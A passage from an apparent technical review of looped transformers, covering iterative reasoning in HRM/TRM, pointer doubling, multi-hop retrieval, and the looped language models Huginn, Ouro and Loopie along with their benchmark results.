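Krishna and colleagues then lined up the attention model's runs by the pass at which it first solved each puzzle. Before that pass, the state kept moving by a roughly constant amount, with no sign of a gradual approach. At the solving pass, the answer state changed by a median of 88% of its own size, compared with 24% one pass earlier. For 99.3% of the puzzles solved after pass 16, this was the largest change so far. The movement then shrank by more than a factor of ten. Of the 875 puzzles the model ever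 solved, 859 stayed solved, and it solved the other 16 again by pass 512.

The solution times suggest that the movement is largely undirected. The late solutions first appeared at a median of pass 62, with the middle half between passes 33 and 130. If every pass after the sixteenth had the same 1.5% chance of producing the solution, the median would also be 62 and the middle half would fall between passes 35 and 108. The actual spread is somewhat wider, possibly because the chance varies between puzzles. A loop that moves at random until it lands near the solution could produce similar times, but so could one that works through the options in order.

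The network's behaviour after it reaches the solution is harder to explain as random movement. Its state keeps changing while the grid is wrong and almost stops changing once the grid is right. These solutions were not in the training data, so the network cannot have memorised which grids to keep. It must respond to something that correct grids have in common, presumably that their digits fit the clues and one another. That amounts to a form of evaluation, even if no part of the network computes a separate score.

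The evaluation is imperfect. Ren and Liu's version of HRM abandoned correct answers on easy puzzles, and *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows a TRM run that approached an incorrect near-fixed point. But Krishna and colleagues found that their unsolved runs typically stayed active to the end. These results come from different models, puzzles and run lengths, so it is unclear how often TRM permanently settles on a wrong grid.

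A solved state doesn't resist every disturbance either. Krishna and colleagues estimated how much one pass enlarges or shrinks a very small change to the state. At pass 512, a change in the direction a solved state was already moving shrank to about 0.3 of its size, but a change in the most sensitive direction grew about 27-fold. The loop is therefore not a contraction, whereas DT-L's is. In the attention model, even changes in the most sensitive direction died out within 16 passes after the puzzle was solved, but in the other model they lasted longer.

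A direct test of whether the network checks that the digits fit would start from a solved state and change one clue so that it conflicts with the grid. If the network's updates depend on this check, the state should start changing again, beginning with the cells that conflict with the new clue. If the state doesn't change, its stability would depend on something other than the rules of Sudoku.

### Many attempts at one puzzle

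HRM and TRM are deterministic, so running the same puzzle from the same starting state gives the same result. A user can get a different run by changing the starting state, adding noise, switching to other weights, or rewriting the puzzle in an equivalent form. Swapping all the 4s and 9s, for example, leaves a Sudoku logically unchanged, but the network receives different numbers and may reach a different answer. The user then swaps the digits back.

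Ren and Liu ran HRM on nine relabellings of each puzzle and took a majority vote among the runs that halted, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting among ten sets of weights saved at different points in training gave 64.2%, and both methods together gave 85.4%. Training on the easier copies as well raised accuracy to 96.9%. On Maze-Hard, swapping the start and the goal and voting across saved weights raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%.

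The attempts are far from independent. If each of nine runs had its own 55% chance on every puzzle, at least one would succeed on 99.9% of puzzles. The actual result was 73.2%, so the runs tend to fail on the same puzzles, or a wrong answer sometimes wins the vote. Some of TRM's failures are easier to avoid. *Speed is Confidence* (Dillon, 2026) found that 89% of the puzzles a single TRM run failed on were solvable under some other relabelling.

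Dillon ran 12 attempts in parallel and took the answer from whichever halted first. This solved 97.2% of puzzles, compared with 91.5% when he averaged all 12 predictions, which mixes runs that have found the solution with runs stuck on a wrong grid. He compares his method with solver portfolios, in which several conventional solvers work on a problem until one finishes. Those solvers search, and they also benefit from repeated attempts when their running times are unpredictable. Ren and Liu cite the gains from repetition as support for the guessing account, but a randomised search would be expected to produce the same gains.

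In these methods, the user's program chooses the relabellings, the network proposes a solution for each relabelled version, and the program makes the final choice. In Dillon's method the network also evaluates the solutions, since its halting head learned to predict whether a grid is right. The combined system generates, evaluates and chooses between candidates, so it searches even if each run only settles towards the nearest attractor. *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, by Corbett, Sood and colleagues, describes a single ordinary run as the special case of such a procedure with one sample and no noise.

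*Input-Conditioned Search* gives the user a role closer to trial and revision. In its example, TRM still headed for the same wrong grid after noise was added to its latent state. Adding a hypothesis to the input changed the update rule, and computer-assisted proofs show that such a change can remove a wrong attractor. In the worked example, the user's program would make the guess by presenting 4 in cell A as if it were a clue, the network would propagate it, and the program would check whether the run ends in a legal grid.

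Other methods introduce the variety during training. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) uses random starting states and adds noise at each iteration, so that correct solutions become attractors that the loop can reach from many places. At test time, users can run more iterations or more starts. Dillon trained a TRM with four parallel starting states and adjusted the weights only for the one with the lowest error on each puzzle. At test time he used a single run from one start, which solved 96.9% of puzzles, nearly as many as the 12 parallel attempts. No outside program proposes or selects anything in that run, so repeated attempts at test time cannot account for its accuracy. The higher score could mean that training improved the loop's search or that it enlarged the region from which the loop settles on the right grid, and we cannot tell which from accuracy alone.

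## Looped transformers on controlled tasks

Researchers disagree about HRM and TRM partly because nobody knows what a latent state should contain halfway through a Sudoku. On simpler tasks, they know the correct intermediate result at every step and can check whether the loop produces it. They can also work out, without training, what a looped transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. In principle, it can run any program, but trained loops have so far used a much narrower range of procedures.

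### What a loop could compute

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) set a transformer's weights by hand so that the loop works like a computer's processor. The user writes a program into the input, which is divided into commands, memory and a scratchpad. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which holds the position of the next command. In each iteration the network copies that command and the numbers it refers to into the scratchpad, does the calculation, writes the result to memory and updates the counter.

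The network uses attention to copy. Each position's label is its number in binary, written with 1s and −1s. Multiplying two labels entry by entry and adding the results gives the highest total only when the labels match. For example, (1, −1, 1) scores 3 with itself and 1 with (1, 1, 1). The network can therefore pick out the position whose number is in the counter.

The computer needs only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps to a named command if the result is zero or less. The following program keeps subtracting A from B until B is no longer positive:

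1. Subtract cell A from cell B. If the result is zero or less, go to command 3.
2. Subtract cell Z from itself. The result is always zero, so go to command 1.
3. Stop.

If A holds 3 and B holds 7, repeatedly subtracting A from B gives 4, then 1, then −2, and the loop reaches command 3 after five iterations. Each iteration executes one command, so nine layers are enough for a program of any length. Looped networks with 13 layers can invert matrices or train a small neural network. Given unlimited memory, SUBLEQ can express any computer program, so this loop could run a backtracking Sudoku solver if someone wrote one into its input. Giannou and colleagues caution that their construction "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

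In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) describe a chain of thought as a loop that produces one word per iteration, whereas a looped transformer can update its vectors at many positions at once. They prove that each iteration of a looped transformer can simulate one step of a chain of thought, though the proof relies on a scratchpad.

They also trained networks to test how much a loop loses by sharing weights. They compared k layers looped L times with an ordinary transformer of k × L layers, which has the same effective depth and L times as many weights. The first task was to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second was to jump back through a string of letters 32 times, each time using the current letter to find the next. The third was to solve a set of linked equations modulo 7. The table gives the accuracy of a single layer used once, the same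 layer looped, and the ordinary transformer.

| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 iterations) | 100.0% (12 layers) |
| 32 jumps | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 iterations) | 99.6% (6 layers) |
| Linked equations | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 iterations) | 73.2% (8 layers) |

These tasks evidently need depth much more than separate weights. Saunshi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained language models on ordinary text. A model with 12 layers looped twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for a 24-layer model without looping. On questions that test remembered facts, the looped model scored 9.3% and the 24-layer model 11.2%. They conclude that looping favours reasoning over memorisation, but leave open why. Each network ran for the same number of iterations in training and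 testing, so the results don't show that extra iterations help. Accuracy alone also doesn't show what an iteration does.

### Iterations as steps of an optimisation

In-context regression offers a more specific hypothesis about what an iteration does. The prompt contains examples generated by a hidden rule, and the network must apply the rule to a new input without any change to its weights. Suppose the examples are 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the rule multiplies by an unknown number w. Gradient descent starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it:

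w ← w + s × Σ x(y − wx)

Here x and y are the input and output of each example, and s is the step size. With s = 0.1 and a first guess of 0, the next three guesses are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. With s = 0.2, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs, a single step reaches 2 exactly. When the inputs have several components, a matrix called a preconditioner plays a similar role to s, scaling the step separately in each direction.

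In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained looped transformers on linear rules, linear rules with few active inputs, decision trees and two-layer neural networks. The looped models performed about as well as ordinary transformers while using fewer weights. Yang and colleagues designed the training so that the answer would improve or converge as the loop continued, as in an iterative algorithm. The models' convergence is therefore weaker evidence that they would learn to converge without that encouragement.

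The theoretical evidence is stronger for linear rules. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Gatmiry and colleagues, who showed that the optimal block performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent per iteration, with a preconditioner close to the ideal one. The training objective for this task therefore rewards refining an estimate.

### Teaching the loop how many steps to take

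In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, Fan, Du and colleagues (2024) asked whether a looped transformer could learn a step that it could reuse on longer inputs. They chose tasks that a known program solves by repeating one simple operation, with the number of repetitions depending on the input's length. To add two binary numbers, for instance, a program can add each column without carrying, move the carries one place left, then repeat with the result and the shifted carries. For 11 + 01 (3 + 1), the first step gives 10 with a carry of 010, the second gives 000 with a carry of 100, and the third gives 100 (4).

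Fan and colleagues gave the network the input, the correct final answer and the number of iterations to run before they compared its output with that answer, but didn't show it these steps. The network ran 12 iterations on a 12-digit problem and 11 on an 11-digit problem. Varying the number of iterations favours a reusable step, as it does in the progressive loss of Bansal and colleagues. The network also had recall, as theirs did.

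After training on parity problems of up to about 20 digits, the looped transformer was nearly perfect on problems with more than 40 digits. It also copied and added almost perfectly on inputs ten digits longer than any in training, while ordinary transformers that wrote their answers one token at a time failed on them. Those transformers were 20 times as deep as the repeated block, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain.

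At test time, a user can either supply the right number of iterations or choose the iteration at which the network is most confident. On addition, copying, multiplication and listing the distinct symbols in a string, the network kept the same answer for some iterations after reaching it, although it wasn't trained to do so. On these tasks, choosing the stopping point separately for each input worked almost as well as choosing one for a whole test set. It worked less well on tasks where the output kept changing.

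The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the number of steps for each training problem. It also applies only to tasks that a single repeated operation can solve. Fan and colleagues show that suitable programs exist and that their networks extrapolate, but not that the networks run those programs. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) gives some direct evidence about a loop's internal steps. In one trained looped transformer, the latent state returned to almost the same place every four iterations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. A program that keeps track of a few discrete states would produce such a cycle.

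### Combining facts stored in the weights

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied a harder problem, in which the network must retrieve the fact needed for each step from its own weights. To complete "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is", a language model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. Ordinary transformers tend to find the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones. If training stored the fact about Lennon's spouse only in the early layers, the later layers can't use it. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so a fact stored in any of them is available at every iteration.

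Kohli and colleagues tested looped transformers on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. The training data included every fact on its own, but its two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, used only 95% of them. The important test used two-hop questions that combined facts from the remaining 5%. A four-layer transformer without a loop failed this test completely. The same four layers learned to answer these questions after about 7,000 passes through the training data when iterated twice, and after about 2,000 when iterated four times.

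The network learned in three stages. It first memorised the training questions. Much later, it began to answer new questions built from facts it had already practised combining, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Once it was almost perfect on those, it learned to combine facts it had seen only individually.

The logit lens showed corresponding changes inside the network. In the first stage, the network gave the final answer without the middle entity (Lennon, in the example) being readable, which suggests memorisation. In the second, the middle entity appeared before the answer. In the third, the same happened for questions that combined facts never combined in training. An eight-layer transformer without a loop could also find the middle entity for these questions, but only around its seventh layer, too late to look up the second fact.

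The deeper questions used 200 entities and ten relations. Training began with single facts and two-hop questions and added another hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to learn questions of up to four hops, then learned questions of up to 19 hops with few more steps, which suggests that finding the rule was much harder than applying it more times.

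To compare training methods, Kohli and colleagues trained several networks on the same questions of up to 12 hops, then allowed them more iterations at test time. A network trained with six iterations could answer questions of up to 14 hops. One trained with eight reached 19 hops, as did one trained with a random number of iterations between two and eight. When they instead trained each network on the deepest questions it could learn, the one with eight iterations learned 16 hops and extrapolated to 24. Networks trained with four or fewer iterations gained nothing from running longer.

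Overthinking limited this extrapolation. As the loop ran, the correct answer's lead in score over the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was lower for deeper questions, so the networks had less margin to lose. Beyond about 15 iterations, the network trained with varying numbers of iterations no longer improved on deeper questions. Recall had largely cured overthinking in the maze networks, but it did not do so here.

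An earlier version of the experiment overstated how deeply the networks could reason. Networks trained on up to 40 hops did well even on 80, but when Kohli and colleagues patched the states of a 60-hop example, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. The end of the chain almost determined the final entity in that data set, so the network could ignore the rest. They rebuilt the data so that each relation was a permutation, sending every entity to a different destination. Different starting points then always lead to different answers, so the network has to use the whole chain.

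Kohli and colleagues tested small models on one family of problems, in which every entity and relation had its own symbol. They don't claim that the results will carry over to large language models, which must also handle varied wording and irrelevant information.

### Following pointers one by one or by doubling

The permutation task of Sesodia and colleagues is simpler because it has only one relation and the prompt lists all its links. At least two quite different procedures can solve it. Suppose eight nodes form the cycle A → F → C → H → B → E → D → G → A, and the task is to find the node seven hops from A. A loop that follows one pointer per iteration reaches G after seven iterations.

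Pointer doubling takes three. Each node begins with a pointer to its successor. In every iteration, each node replaces its pointer with the pointer held by the node it points to, which doubles the distance covered:

| Starting node | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 hop | F | E | H | G | D | C | A | B |
| After 2 hops | C | D | B | A | G | H | F | E |
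| After 4 hops | B | A | D | C | F | E | H | G |

The walk can use each row as soon as it is computed. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, it goes from A to F, then to H, then to G. Following k pointers this way takes about log₂(k) iterations, so following 1,000 takes ten iterations instead of 1,000. This method needs more memory, because the network must update a pointer for every node, while the slower method only has to remember the current node. Saunshi and colleagues prove a closely related result, that a single looped layer can combine n elements of a mathematical group in a number of iterations proportional to log n.

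Trained networks did not take this route where researchers could follow their steps. Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe for each node on an eight-hop walk and recorded when each node became readable. In two of three runs, a two-layer block with 16 iterations advanced about one hop per iteration and finished by the twelfth. A four-layer block with eight iterations kept roughly the same pace, although the first hop took two iterations and a later iteration covered two hops. An eight-layer block with four iterations made several hops per iteration. The number of iterations available in training therefore influenced the pace, and an iteration didn't correspond to a fixed step of the algorithm.

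The fastest network finished in about as many iterations as doubling would need, so its iteration count doesn't show which method it used. The slower networks are more informative because they visited nodes in order, and doubling would skip most of those nodes. They also went forwards around the circle when going backwards would have been quicker. In the run that Sesodia and colleagues checked, on a 12-hop question, the probes could read all 12 forward nodes, but the three on the backward route stayed below the readability threshold.

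Activation patching gave causal evidence, because the network finished whichever walk the researchers inserted. In two of three runs, it did so every time the replacement came after the second iteration. In the third run, the replacement had to come after the sixth.

Two results complicate this account. One run of the two-layer network reached the right answer by the tenth iteration, although a linear probe could not read most of the intermediate nodes at any iteration. That run may have used another method or stored the nodes in a form the probe can't detect. The second result comes from patching in a state from a prompt with different links. If the state held only the current node, the network should have continued from that node along its own prompt's links. It did so in only one of five runs of the four-layer network, and in at most 19% of cases in that run. The state may therefore also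 carry information about the links.

Looping also made the task easier to learn. At the highest learning rate, the four-layer block with eight iterations succeeded in all five runs, while an ordinary 32-layer transformer succeeded in none. At a lower rate, the ordinary transformer succeeded in four of five, but nearly all of the intermediate nodes became readable only in its last few layers. Both architectures can represent a solution, but sharing weights seems to lead training to one that spreads the steps across the iterations.

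### When training allows only enough time for doubling

Zhang and colleagues' setup favoured learning a doubling method more strongly. In one of their tasks, the model receives a list of rearrangements of four objects and must output, at each position, the combined effect of all the rearrangements up to that point. This task generalises prefix sums, so the doubling method would again take five iterations for 32 items.

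The networks instead solved the list from left to right, extending the correct part by a constant number of positions per iteration. Networks trained with as many iterations as items advanced one position per iteration. Those trained with half as many iterations advanced two, and those with a quarter as many advanced four. Across 23 networks, the speed was almost exactly proportional to the speed needed to finish the list within the number of training iterations.

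Even when the iteration budget grew only with the logarithm of the list's length, which was more than enough for a doubling method, the small networks moved along the list about two positions per iteration and got the later positions wrong. With 32 items, they had 69% of positions right after eight iterations and 97% after 16, so they needed more iterations of the same procedure. By 48 iterations, accuracy fell to 78%. Giving the networks the positional information that doubling would need did not change their method.

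Zhang and colleagues confirmed the left-to-right order by replacing the state at one position partway through a run. This damaged only later positions that the solved stretch had not yet reached. They also used the measured speed v to decide when to halt. Stopping after n/v iterations on a list of n items came close to the best accuracy available at any stopping point.

They argue that sharing weights leads networks to learn the serial method, because earlier work found that ordinary transformers learn parallel methods on this family of tasks. Their own comparison shows only that networks with separate layers and the same total number of weights extrapolated worse or didn't learn the task at all.

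The serial method also has a limited range. Zhang and colleagues trained four networks with one iteration per bit on the 32-bit prefix-sum data used by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Two extrapolated well to 128 bits, but none solved any 256-bit strings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the networks of Bansal and colleagues reached 512 bits because convolution keeps distant positions from interfering with the calculation, as they can under attention.

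Kohli and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, though less directly. Their networks learned questions of up to 13 hops when trained with six iterations and up to 16 hops with eight. If each iteration had doubled the number of hops the networks could handle, two more iterations should have allowed about four times as many. Limits on memory or training could also explain the small gain.

### Whether any of these tasks needs search

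None of these tasks needs search. Parity, addition, the permutation task, the rearrangement task and the multi-hop questions of Kohli and colleagues can all be solved without proposing and rejecting candidates. A network could still guess an answer and test it, but the probes found the nodes of a single walk. Regression comes closest to search, because gradient descent measures the error of its current estimate before correcting it. But it updates one estimate and never compares it with an alternative, so it is better described as refinement.

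A small change to the permutation task would make search useful: give some nodes two successors and name a destination in the question, so that the network has to find which branch leads there. Researchers could train probes for the nodes on both branches, check whether the wrong branch could be decoded at first but not later, and patch the state to test whether reaching a dead end caused the change. The network might still solve the task without trying routes, for instance by using doubling to record which nodes each node can reach.

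Even the serial procedures may depend on unusually favourable training. Sesodia and colleagues note that their task has a correct node at every step and that they trained on every number of hops, while ordinary language-model training has neither feature. They do not claim that a loop would learn to advance this way without those conditions.

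## Language models with a looped block: Huginn, Ouro and their successors

Since 2025, researchers have trained looped transformers with billions of parameters on ordinary text, which has no labels for the correct intermediate states or the number of steps needed. These models learn to use the iterations they are trained with, especially on mathematics. Running more iterations than in training has seldom helped, and one of the largest models runs each of its layers only twice.

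### Huginn

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that learned from about 800 billion tokens, with a heavy share of code and mathematics. It works in three stages:

e = P(x)

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1}), for i from 1 to r

p = C(s_r)

The prelude P has two layers and turns the text x into an array e. The recurrent block R has four layers and updates the latent state s. The coda C has two layers and turns the last state into a probability p for each possible next token. With r = 32 iterations, the effective depth is 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores weights for only eight.

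Huginn takes two features from the maze and prefix-sum networks. It has recall, because the array e enters the block at every iteration, and its first state s_0 is random noise, which is meant to encourage path independence. Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to gradient descent, which also needs the data at every step. They also tried giving the block the iteration number as an input, but those models could not extrapolate.

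Training draws the number of iterations at random, with an average of about 32 and occasional much longer runs. The loss uses only the prediction after the last iteration, and backpropagation covers only the last eight iterations to save memory.

A network trained to predict the next token can learn to do so without using its loop. In one failed training run, the model's output stopped depending on the incoming state, and it predicted text equally well after one iteration or 32. In another, repeated mixing made all the token vectors almost identical. Geiping and colleagues got the loop to work only after they changed the model's normalisation (the operations that rescale vectors to a standard size) and lowered the learning rate.

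The table gives the finished model's accuracy, in per cent, on multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score 25%. ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects.

| Test | 1 iteration | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 47.1 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
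| ARC-Easy | 34.9 | 57.2 | 66.1 | 68.4 | 69.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 24.1 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag | 29.3 | 36.1 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| MMLU | 23.6 | 23.3 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 31.4 |

SciQ scores level off by 16 iterations and ARC-Easy scores nearly do, while the other scores are still rising at 32. Geiping and colleagues write in a figure caption that HellaSwag is near its peak after eight iterations, which conflicts with these numbers.

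The gain was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Huginn solved none of them with one iteration and 42% with 32. A version with weights averaged over the last part of training solved 47% with 64 iterations, but the averaging may explain some or all of that increase.

The point where accuracy levels off also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stopped rising after 8 to 12 iterations when the prompt held only the question, after about 20 when it included one worked example, and after about 32 when it included 25 to 50. Extra iterations seem to help the model use more of the prompt. But the number of iterations needed does not simply rise with difficulty. When Geiping and colleagues stopped iterating on each token once its prediction had settled, tokens in answers about moral scenarios took 3.5 more iterations on average than those in answers about high-school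 mathematics.

To isolate the effect of the loop, they also trained a model of the same design that passes through the block only once. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 2% of GSM8K, compared with 10% for the looped model. The looped model performs about 16 times as many layer evaluations per token, so this comparison shows that looping improves accuracy for the same number of stored weights, but not that it is the best use of the computation.

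### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers four times. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, for an effective depth of 96, and the larger has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, for an effective depth of 192. Ouro has no recall, since the text enters only at the start. It was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn.

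Huginn's training scores one prediction per token, but Ouro's scores a prediction after every loop. A gate also outputs a probability of stopping after each loop, and the overall stopping probabilities p_t follow from these as in PonderNet. For each token, training minimises

Σ p_t × ℓ_t − β × H(p)

Here ℓ_t is the error of the prediction after loop t, and H(p) = −Σ p_t log p_t is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when the model is equally likely to stop after any of the four loops. Without the entropy term, the last loop tends to have the lowest error, so the gate shifts probability to it. That loop then receives more of the training signal and improves further, until the gate never stops early. Unlike PonderNet's geometric prior, which favours early stopping, the entropy term favours no particular loop.

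Zhu and colleagues then froze the language model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop would reduce the error by more than a small threshold. On MMLU, this gate reached about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% for four loops on every token. A rule that ended the loop once the latent state was barely changing came within one or two points.

The next table gives accuracy for different numbers of loops. The "Thinking" models are versions that Zhu and colleagues trained further to write out long chains of thought, so they use both loops and written reasoning. OlympiadBench and AIME are sets of competition problems.

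| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 69.5 | 66.8 |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 57.0 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

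Most of the gain comes from the second loop, and every row peaks between the third and the fifth. The larger Thinking model loses about half of its competition score by the eighth loop. This decline is much steeper than the one on MMLU, possibly because errors accumulate in a long chain of thought, where each token becomes input for the next.

One measure, safety, kept improving up to eight loops. Zhu and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and had another language model rate the safety of the replies. Getting a safer rating may take less precision than solving a competition problem, so this is weak evidence that the extra loops still do useful computation.

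### Knowledge and reasoning

Ouro's advantage over ordinary models is greatest in mathematics. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, while Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model nearly three times its size, scored 59.6%. On MMLU, which depends more on stored facts, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3-4B scored 73.2%. The two models were trained on different data, so the difference in mathematics can't all be attributed to looping.

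To test the distinction, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies and measured how much information about the people each model had stored. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter, so looping four times did not let a model of the same size store more facts.

Zhu and colleagues then tested models on MANO, the modular arithmetic task, with expressions of length up to 24. On the longest expressions, a three-layer network looped four times answered 92.2% correctly. The same three layers used once got 11.0%, and an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8%. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn questions that combine three invented facts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that looping improves how a model uses and combines its knowledge but doesn't increase how much it can store. Saunshi and colleagues found the same in smaller models.

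Zhu and colleagues describe the loop as searching the graph of facts stored in the weights. They prove that a one-layer looped transformer can determine which nodes of a graph can be reached from which others, in a number of loops that grows with the logarithm of the longest distance between nodes. The construction joins known paths in parallel, so the distance it covers doubles with each loop, much as in pointer doubling. It never tries a route and rejects it, so it isn't search in the sense used here. It also requires every position to attend to every other, whereas a language model's tokens can attend only to earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not by itself explain Ouro's performance.

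### Why the number of loops has fallen

Huginn averages 32 iterations, Ouro runs four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model released in July 2026, runs two. Part of the decline is due to Ouro repeating a larger block than Huginn. Huginn repeats four layers and Ouro repeats 24 or 48, so at their usual iteration counts the smaller Ouro is only somewhat shallower than Huginn, and the larger one is deeper.

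Training with many loops can also be unstable. Ouro began training with eight loops, but its error jumped and its gradients oscillated, so Zhu and colleagues switched to four after three trillion tokens. They suspect that small disturbances grew as the gradients passed back through the repeated layers. Huginn partly avoids this problem by tracking gradients through only its last eight iterations.

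The main reason is that repeating a whole model N times multiplies the computation for each training token by about N, and a developer could use that computation to train a larger model instead. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Loop the Loopies!* that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters. They propose a 112-billion-parameter comparison for Huginn, but that is too high because only 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the loop. Thirty-two passes through those, plus the rest of the model, amount to roughly 50 billion. Geiping and colleagues give the same figure for Huginn's computation in use, and estimate that training it took about as much computation as training a 32-billion-parameter model. With that much training computation, Huginn roughly matched the first version of OLMo, an ordinary seven-billion-parameter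 model, on most standard tests, though it did much better on mathematics.

### Loops or more parameters

*Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) directly compares looped models with ordinary ones. In the first experiments, every model was trained on the same 336 billion tokens. Each looped model stored 28 layers and, by reusing layers, applied 112 in total. One ordinary model had the same 28 layers, used once. The other had 112 separate layers and performed about as much computation as the looped models. The figures are accuracy in per cent, and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

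| | 28 layers, used once | Ouro-style loop | Huginn-style loop | 112 separate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored parameters | 0.73 billion | 0.73 billion | 0.73 billion | 2.9 billion |
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 25.2 | 28.5 | 29.0 | 38.8 |

Looping recovered most of the gap on GSM8K, under half of it on MATH500 and about a quarter on TriviaQA. For the same computation, extra parameters helped more than looping on every test, but they take four times as much memory.

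The gap narrowed in mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many alternative sub-networks. Huang and colleagues trained such models on 500 billion tokens. A Huginn-style model with eight billion stored parameters beat an ordinary one with 32 billion on GSM8K, 83.6% to 80.8%, and tied with it on MATH500, but trailed it by eight points on TriviaQA. They trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to random variation between training runs.

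Huang and colleagues also added the parts of Huginn's design one at a time. Putting the loop between a prelude and a coda raised the Ouro-style model's MATH500 score from 20.8% to 32.8%. Adding recall lowered it to 29.2% but improved results on coding and on questions that depend on the prompt. Then starting from random noise gave mixed results. They did not run the models beyond their trained depth, where recall and random starts are meant to help, so these results don't settle whether the two features are worth keeping.

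Scaling laws, which predict a model's error from its size and training, can quantify the diminishing returns from extra loops. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, cite a law that Schwethelm and colleagues fitted to models of equal depth, with an exponent of 0.46 for repetition. If this means that r passes through shared layers are worth about r^0.46 passes through separate ones, four loops are worth 1.9 separate passes and 32 loops are worth 4.9. Each loop takes the same computation but adds less than the one before. At equal training computation, the looped models had higher error.

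Results for Parcae, a looped model by Prairie and colleagues (2026), are more favourable when model size is limited. With 770 million parameters, Parcae had a perplexity of 12.49 on held-out text, against 13.08 for an ordinary transformer of the same size. A transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, reached 11.95. Parcae's loop closed about half of the gap between the two transformers without the extra parameters or data.

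Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to win at equal cost. Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model that stores 20 billion parameters and uses about two billion for each token. They derived it from an ordinary model with 30 billion parameters as follows:

1. Halve the number of stored layers from 48 to 24 and run each one twice, which keeps the number of layer evaluations the same.
2. Use the memory this frees to process twice as many sequences at once on each chip, which shortens each training step.
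3. Enlarge the model until a training step takes as long as it did for the ordinary one. This gave 27 layers with 2,304 numbers per token instead of 2,048.

Gao and colleagues report that Loopie substantially outperforms the ordinary model when both are trained for the same amount of time on the team's own hardware. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more arithmetic, so its advantage depends partly on how efficiently the chips run. A comparison at equal arithmetic would be less favorable to Loopie.

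Loopie also repeats its layers in a different order. Ouro runs layers 1, 2 and 3 and then starts again at 1, while Loopie runs layer 1 twice, then layer 2 twice, and so on. In a smaller version of Loopie, this order overtook Ouro's after about 1.2 trillion training tokens. But it means the model doesn't use all its layers to draft an answer that another loop could improve. The loop therefore saves memory but gives the user no obvious way to make the model think longer.

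### Running past the trained number of loops

Ouro's decline after four loops could have several causes. Viakhirev and colleagues examined one feature of its design, the normalisation of its latent state at the end of every loop. Such normalisation is usually explained as a way to keep the state from growing until the model fails.

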